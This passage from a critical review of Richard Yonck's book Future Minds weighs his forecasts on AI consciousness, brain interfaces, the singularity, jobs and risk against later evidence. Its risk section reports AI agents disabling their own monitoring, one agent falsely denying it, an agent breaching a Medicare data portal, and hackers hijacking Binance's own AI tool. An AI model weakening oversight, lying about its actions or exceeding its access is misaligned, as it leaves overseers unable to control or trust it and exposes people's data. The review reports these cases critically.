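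Opinions diverged further in late 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, thinks AI is already conscious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue from the architecture of current neural networks that they are unlikely to be conscious. They add that even a conscious system might not be a candidate for personhood, since frontier AI increasingly works as a swarm. This adds usefully to Yonck's question, because if a thousand copies of a model work on a task and then stop, proof that they were conscious would not settle how many persons there had been.

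*Behaviourism's revenge* describes a growing number of users who already say that their AI assistants or companions are conscious or have real feelings, and discusses how scientists should respond if the belief becomes common. Yonck's chapter prepared readers for this better than for any other development in chatbots since it was published.

### Augmented humans and the limit on input

Yonck expects technology to change human minds as well as machines. He told Hawkins that people will "inevitably" see every kind of physical and mental augmentation, naming retinal implants, bionic contact lenses and brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer. When Hawkins suggested standard bodies as a cure for racism, Yonck replied that uniform bodies or thoughts would fail catastrophically, because a species needs diversity to survive.

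In the near term, he expects BCIs that let people search the internet or pass a problem to a remote computer with fairly simple mental commands. The answers would come back through smart glasses, contact lenses or hearing implants rather than through the BCI. A deep two-way connection might be "perhaps centuries" away.

Medical BCIs have already gone beyond simple commands to decoding speech. Littlejohn and colleagues (2025), in *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, placed 253 electrodes on the brain of a woman who could not speak after a stroke. A computer turned her silent attempts to speak into a synthetic voice at 47.5 words a minute, about a third of ordinary conversational speed, using a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded sentences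 that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying. At best, they decoded 74% of words correctly with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. They also tested a password that the user had to imagine before decoding began, so that the device would not pick up private thoughts.

Both of these systems read from the brain, and writing to it is less advanced. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that AI-driven interfaces will do both within a decade, but the writing it describes is the adjustment of neural activity in patients whose disorders resist other treatment. Changing the rhythm of a group of cells can relieve a symptom without conveying any facts.

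Yonck expects slow progress on the deeper kind of connection because nobody really understands the brain's code, individual brains differ, and minds and memories are emergent properties of very complex activity. The third reason adds less than it seems to, because emergent properties can be easy to change. The temperature of a room is emergent, since no single molecule has one, yet a heater can change it. The difficulty in putting a particular memory into a brain is knowing which of a vast number of connections to alter, which his first reason already covers.

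He also argues from a limit on how fast the brain can take things in. Nobody will download a library or learn kung fu in an instant, he told Hawkins, because language "consistently tops out at about 41 bytes per second". He seems to have confused bytes with bits, since a byte is eight bits. The best-known measurement is by Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, who recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied two quantities:

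information rate = syllables per second × bits per syllable

Japanese speakers produce about eight syllables a second with roughly five bits in each, while Vietnamese speakers produce about five with roughly eight bits in each. Other languages are also close to the average of 39 bits per second, or just under 5 bytes.

Yonck's figure equals 328 bits per second, more than eight times the measured rate. At that speed, the brain could take in a ten-hour audiobook in about 70 minutes. Correcting the figure helps his argument because it makes the bottleneck narrower.

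The argument has a different weakness, which is that Coupé and colleagues measured how fast people talk. Listeners can follow recordings played at one and a half times normal speed, and most people read silently faster than they speak, so the limit on understanding must be somewhat higher than 39 bits per second. More importantly, the kung fu fantasy involves changing the brain's connections directly, and the speed of speech doesn't show how fast a machine could do that. Yonck's better reason for doubting the fantasy is that nobody knows which connections to change.

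### Superintelligence and the singularity

Library Journal quotes the book's definition of the technological singularity as the point at which rapidly self-improving computers produce a superintelligent system "permanently outperforming collective human cognition on multiple measures". Outperforming everyone's combined thinking is a high standard, but "multiple measures" could lower it considerably. Computers already beat all of humanity at arithmetic and chess, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became a superhuman chess player by playing against itself, yet nobody calls these achievements the singularity. Only the word "superintelligent" excludes them, so the definition needs to specify which measures count. "Permanently" is also a practical problem, because nobody could confirm at the time that the lead would last.

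Yonck sounded less sure of the whole idea when he spoke to Fisher. On an exponential curve, he said, we are "always in the knee", the bend where slow growth seems to turn fast, so perhaps we are always close to a singularity and never reach one. The first half of this is correct. If capability c grows in proportion to itself, then

dc/dt = kc

and c doubles at regular intervals. Anyone who moves one doubling along the curve and redraws it on an axis twice as tall will get the same picture. The bend depends on the scale of the graph.

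If growth feeds on itself more strongly, so that dc/dt = kc², then c = c₀/(1 − kc₀t), where c₀ is the starting value, and c becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kc₀). This is a mathematical singularity, though a shortage of energy, materials or data would stop a real system first.

By the book's definition, the singularity requires only that machines pass a certain level and stay above it. An exponential curve passes any fixed level exactly once, whether or not it has a bend. For the singularity to stay out of reach, human ability would have to keep rising as fast as machine ability, presumably through augmentation. Yonck's own view of brain-computer interfaces makes this unlikely. People can take in only a few bytes a second, and deep connections are perhaps centuries away, so people will not keep up with machines whose ability doubles every few years.

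### Uploading and the far future

Uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. When Hawkins asked about "downloadable minds", Yonck replied that many new kinds of mind might become possible with a deep two-way interface, and gave his estimate of centuries. His argument about the input limit concerns information entering a brain, whereas uploading takes information out, but it also shows why nobody could upload a mind by talking. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections between its cells. Recording the strength of each in one byte would take 800 trillion bits, and dictating them at 39 bits per second would take about 650,000 years. A machine would have to scan the brain's structure instead.

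Even a perfect brain scan might not save anyone's life. If the scan leaves the original person unharmed, two people then remember the same childhood, and the original has gained nothing. Destroying the original brain during the scan would leave only the copy, but it wouldn't make the copy any more the same person. In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls herself a transhumanist and hopes for radical life extension, still considers uploading an ill-conceived goal. Someone who sees themselves as a pattern of memories and character could reply that the pattern has survived, and that having two of them is merely unfamiliar.

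It is also unclear whether the copy would feel anything. Yonck thinks the mind emerges from complex brain activity. If it depends only on how that activity is organised, a computer with the same organisation should have a mind too. But if Seth is right that consciousness depends on being alive, an upload could describe its happy childhood in detail while experiencing nothing. Its relatives, like Weizenbaum's secretary, would then be responding emotionally to a program that felt nothing.

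The book is most optimistic about the far future. Library Journal reports that Yonck imagines people enjoying space tourism while working with benign, inscrutably complex AI to draw energy from quasars and black holes. Minds of any kind will eventually need such a source, because maintaining their order takes usable energy and the stars will burn out.

Black holes are a sensible choice of energy source. Fusing hydrogen, as the Sun does, releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy. Gas spiralling into a black hole can release about 6% if the hole is not spinning and up to about 42% if it spins as fast as possible. In 1969 the physicist Roger Penrose showed that one could in principle also extract energy from the hole's spin.

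Quasars, the very bright regions around giant black holes that are swallowing gas, are less convenient. The nearest is nearly 600 million light years away, and quasars usually last for less time than the journey would take, so travellers would probably arrive to find it dark. They would do better to feed gas to the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, about 26,000 light years away.

The partnership is harder to assess than the power supply. If the AI is too complex for people to understand, they can judge whether it is benign only by how it behaves towards them, and Yonck's chapter on chatbots gives good reasons to be careful with such evidence.

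## The book's timelines, its view of risk and its reception

*Future Minds* came out more than two and a half years before ChatGPT, so Yonck's views on today's language models come from later interviews and essays. The forecast attached to the book itself is much looser. The publisher's online description refers to "the possibility of superintelligences leading to the Singularity later this century", which covers eighty years and presents the Singularity only as possible.

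To check Yonck's later forecasts, readers need to know when he made them. *Futurist Richard Yonck* is VinZant's podcast interview with him from December 2021. Yonck also wrote two undated essays for the Association of Professional Futurists. In *Questioning Our Assumptions About the Future of AI*, he writes that a Google engineer claimed "last year" that a chatbot was sentient. That claim made news in June 2022, so the essay dates from 2023. *Challenging Our Narratives About the Future of Work* cites a survey from August 2024, so he must have finished it that month or later.

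His conversation with Fisher must have taken place in March 2026. Yonck mentions that news had broken "just today" of $1.3 billion in funding for a start-up run by Yann LeCun, formerly a head of AI research at Meta. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported the funding on 10 March but put it at $1.03 billion, so either Yonck misspoke or the transcript is wrong.

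| Date | Where | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Publisher's description of the book | Superintelligence, and possibly the singularity, later this century |
| December 2021 | VinZant | AGI "many, many decades away"; true self-driving cars "probably 2030 or beyond"; digital assistants dependable enough for routine work within ten years |
| 2023 | APF | Superintelligence a distant concern "for some time to come" |
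| August 2024 or later | Yonck | Many workplace tasks beyond AI "for the foreseeable future" |
| March 2026 | Fisher | Large language models "a dead end eventually"; "a long way to go" to human-level AI |

Yonck told VinZant that he had once expected AI to grasp context sooner than it did, and that people in the early 2000s had forecast self-driving cars by about 2017. He then gave his most cautious estimate of AGI less than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

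### Learning from experience

Yonck expects a long wait mainly because people learn by living in the world and language models do not. In 2021 he pointed out that a neural network tends to lose an old task when it is retrained on a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and concluded that such a network is "not actually learning". He hoped for a "third wave" of AI that would build on what it already knew, and expected a good deal of progress on it over the next decade or two.

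By 2026 Yonck was looking to LeCun for an alternative to language models. LeCun warned that the industry's emphasis on them could stall the development of genuinely intelligent systems, and called for designs that reason about the physical world (NYU, 2026).

Events have refuted one part of this argument, the claim that language models only reflect back what people have put on the web, because models have since answered two mathematical questions whose answers nobody had found. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operation that stretches and turns an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero,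 into itself. Claude built one that does not. Two days later, according to GeekRadar (2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

Even if these proofs recombine known steps, human proofs do too, and Yonck concedes in the 2023 essay that many people produce their own work by combining earlier knowledge.

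The argument from experience is stronger outside mathematics. A model can practise on proofs and computer code because a program can check the results, and this practice gives it a kind of experience without a body. Most work can't be checked this way. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

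The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A new employee might have many of these faults and lose them after a year in the office. This is roughly Yonck's point about missing experience, applied to research instead of gravity.

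Results on the Remote Labor Index point the other way. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 thirteen months later.

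That raises the odds, p/(1 − p), from 0.026 to 0.70, or about 27-fold. The same rise again would bring the score to about 95% by the end of 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the projects still unsolved are presumably harder. But for AGI to be "many, many decades away", either this growth would have to stall or freelance projects would have to leave out most of what human minds do.

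Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whose definition of intelligence Yonck might have used, has a much earlier forecast. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reports his provisional estimate for a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Yonck would be suspicious of a forecast from Legg. He told Fisher that the leaders of AI companies promote their own invention as the most important ever, and that inventors have always tended to believe this of their work. However, Legg has given dates around 2028 since at least 2011, so he did not adopt this one for the current boom.

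All this makes the 2021 forecast much less plausible, but only the arrival of AGI could refute it, and Epoch AI's results suggest that AGI has not arrived.

Yonck's "dead end" forecast is harder to judge. He said that a language model cannot lead to superintelligence "in and of itself", but developers now train these models by trial and error and connect them to other software. If such a system became superintelligent, he could attribute that to the additions. The forecast would be easier to test if he had specified what could be added to a language model before it no longer counted as one.

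### Specialised minds and important times

Because Yonck sees every species as a specialist, he writes in the 2023 essay that "general intelligence doesn't exist". He also argues there that computers generally work faster and better when engineers specialise them, and that hobbling a machine to make it copy human skills exactly would be wasteful.

The first point is true of humans, but it gives no reason for a long wait. If human intelligence is a narrow collection of skills, a machine has less to match. The word can also be useful without a perfectly general system, since Legg and Hutter's definition treats generality as a matter of degree. Yonck used the term when he gave VinZant a date. Two years later he gave a more careful answer that would have been useful the first time, writing that when AGI arrives "will have a great deal to do with how we define it".

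The point about specialisation still holds for chess, where dedicated programs beat language models, but it holds less well elsewhere. AFP (2026) reports in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026. A specialised program might have been more efficient, but somebody would have had to write it.

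Yonck also distrusts the feeling that the present is special, which he calls chronocentrism. He told Hawkins that people in every age have tended to think their own time uniquely important and quite possibly the last. The idea goes back to his reading of Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* at about twelve. He took from it that inventions were arriving ever faster, but later suspected that writers pay more attention to recent ones. This is one reason he doubts Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in the mid-2040s.

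Chronocentrism is a good reason to discount a feeling that the present is special, but it has little bearing on a measurement, such as a test score that has gone from 2.5% to 41.3%. In 1939 one could have accused physicists of chronocentrism for thinking that splitting uranium would change warfare, and they were right. Yonck himself doesn't apply the idea very strictly. He told Fisher that he largely believes the present is a major turning point, and his history of the whole universe devotes an entire part to one century.

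### Cars, assistants and jobs

Yonck forecast "true" self-driving cars for "2030 or beyond". On the engineering scale he was using, a level 4 car drives itself only in certain places or conditions, while a level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. He told VinZant that the technology had already reached level 4. Waymo had also opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By "true", Yonck must therefore have meant something close to level 5, and it is too early in 2026 to judge his forecast fairly.

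Yonck's forecast for digital assistants was more accurate. He expected software "emissaries" that would know a person's preferences, book flights and perhaps attend an interview. When VinZant asked about the next decade, he was confident that they would be dependable enough for the workplace. After half that time, agents can complete 41% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. That goes beyond booking flights, although a business might not call that success rate dependable.

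Yonck is more sceptical of forecasts that automation will eliminate jobs. In his essay on work, he describes a 2013 Oxford study as a forecast that automation would replace 47% of jobs within twenty years. He then points out that, about halfway through that period, the United States had added millions of jobs in every year except 2020. But Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote the study, estimated how many jobs were at high risk of automation. They did not predict how many would be lost, so strong job growth is more a reason to doubt the headlines than the study.

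His better argument is that employers hire people for roles, and a role contains more tasks than anyone can easily list, many of which involve dealing with customers and colleagues. AI can therefore greatly speed up one task without replacing the person who does it. The Remote Labor Index partly challenges this argument because it grades whole projects, but a freelance project is still much narrower than most jobs.

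In the essay, Yonck also raised a doubt about his preferred future, in which people and AI work as partners. He cited an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Those who used GPT-4 on common tasks finished 12.5% more of them and worked 25% faster, but on uncommon tasks they were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. The weakest consultants gained most. Yonck wondered whether AI might push everyone towards the average and leave workers less skilled. He still recommended the partnership again to Fisher, with people supplying intuition and creativity and checking the machine's mistakes. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of these effects has probably changed. The worry about lost skills may have grown, since people who rarely do the work will find it harder to check.

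### Opting out, safeguards and misuse

Yonck gave his fullest account of risk to Hawkins in August 2022. He thinks most inventions are almost certain to appear once their time comes, so a developer who opts out only falls behind. In his view, an early developer can guide the technology and build in "foundational safeguards", and he would prefer this to happen "in the light rather than in the shadows". He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons.

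The difficulty is that safeguards take time. Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by L months and needs s months to add them. It can do so and stay ahead only if

s < L

On Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level in November 2026, so L was close to zero for the two leaders. Yonck's reason for starting early is the fear of falling behind, but when the leaders are this close, that fear is also a reason to skimp on the safeguards.

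He leaves out the option of countries agreeing to limit AI instead of racing or falling behind. This is surprising, because he gave Hawkins a good example of such an agreement. He credits regulation and international treaties with the recovery of the ozone layer, which chemicals called CFCs had been damaging. Each country could accept limits because the others did too. AI would be harder to police than refrigerants, but an agreement is still an option.

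Yonck told Hawkins that we have "far more to fear" from people misusing AI than from what AI might one day do by itself. He accepted that AGI could make many precautions useless, and said this could be "a very thorny problem". He has ranked these risks fairly consistently. In 2021 his biggest fears concerned algorithms that influence people, and in 2023 he wanted to give priority to the risk from AI as a "tool and weapon wielded by human intent".

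The incidents of 2026 partly support him. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. But the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the other steps in the theft needed no AI, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as damage from AI misuse.

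AI agents have also caused unintended trouble. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

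Misuse caused the greater harm in these cases. But Yonck was comparing misuse with what AI could "one day" do, and small incidents are weak evidence of how large later ones could be. The monitoring cases are a bigger problem for his argument, because OpenAI is the kind of early developer he had in mind, and its agents weakened a safeguard it had built.

### Reviews, endorsements and course use

Library Journal, a trade magazine for librarians, gave *Future Minds* a short, mixed review. The reviewer called the attempt to define intelligence "prolonged" and suggested that people might not share Yonck's optimism if they remember the Nutri-Matic, a machine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that analyses a customer's tastes in detail and then serves a drink that barely resembles tea. More seriously, the reviewer wrote that Yonck does not adequately address how AI might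 perpetuate or worsen existing social problems. The reviewer still recommended the book to futurists and science fiction readers.

Yonck defended his optimism to Hawkins by arguing that people have consistently overcome enormous challenges, citing vaccines, the ozone layer and the repair of the Y2K computer bug. He expects new threats and new solutions to keep following each other. These are real successes, and the last two also show that warnings can be useful even if people later think there was never a problem. But a species that had failed to overcome a challenge of this kind would not have survived to discuss it. As with the origin of life, looking only at survivors makes success seem more certain than it was.

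Yonck has said much about social problems since the book came out. He told VinZant that some machine intelligence is "skewed and biased", and worried that if rich people could fly over the traffic, the services everyone else relies on might deteriorate. He wants designers to assess a technology's likely effects early, which he thinks might have helped with social media. The 2023 essay lists surveillance, predatory marketing, profiling and "AI colonialism" among the things that deserve more concern. These later comments show that he cares about the subject, but they don't answer a criticism of the 2020 book.

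Readers on Goodreads, where the book averages about 3.8 out of 5 from 98 ratings, disagree along similar lines. B. Rule, who wrote the harshest of the longer reviews, calls the book "a religious text" that treats superintelligence as inevitable, and finds it politically and economically naïve. A reader called Richard reports that Yonck does ask whether anyone should build an AI that might regard people as ants, and whether hackers could get into brain implants. Both may be right, because B. Rule complains that such questions come up only in passing. Readers also differ on the best part of the book. B. Rule preferred the early universe, while a reader called Allison most liked the present century.

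On the same site, Tim Morgan, a professional futurist, compares the book to Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* and calls its facts "impeccable". That is too generous, since Yonck wrongly says that Enrico Fermi won a Nobel Prize for the nuclear reactor.

Two of the book's better-known endorsers are David Christian, the historian who coined the term Big History, and David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Both know subjects on which Yonck relies heavily, so their support is some evidence in the book's favour. But publishers usually ask for endorsements before publication and print only the favourable ones, which seldom mention what the expert thought was wrong with the book.

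Library Journal's reviewer also thought that teachers in the humanities and social sciences could use *Future Minds* to start discussions about technology. According to the promotional biography *futurist richard yonck*, students in college courses around the world read both of his books on AI. The speakers' agency A-Speakers describes only *Heart of the Machine* as "required reading at universities", and neither source names a course. In academic writing, Jeff Robbins drew on *Future Minds* in Technology and Society for its definition of intelligence and its account of early tools.
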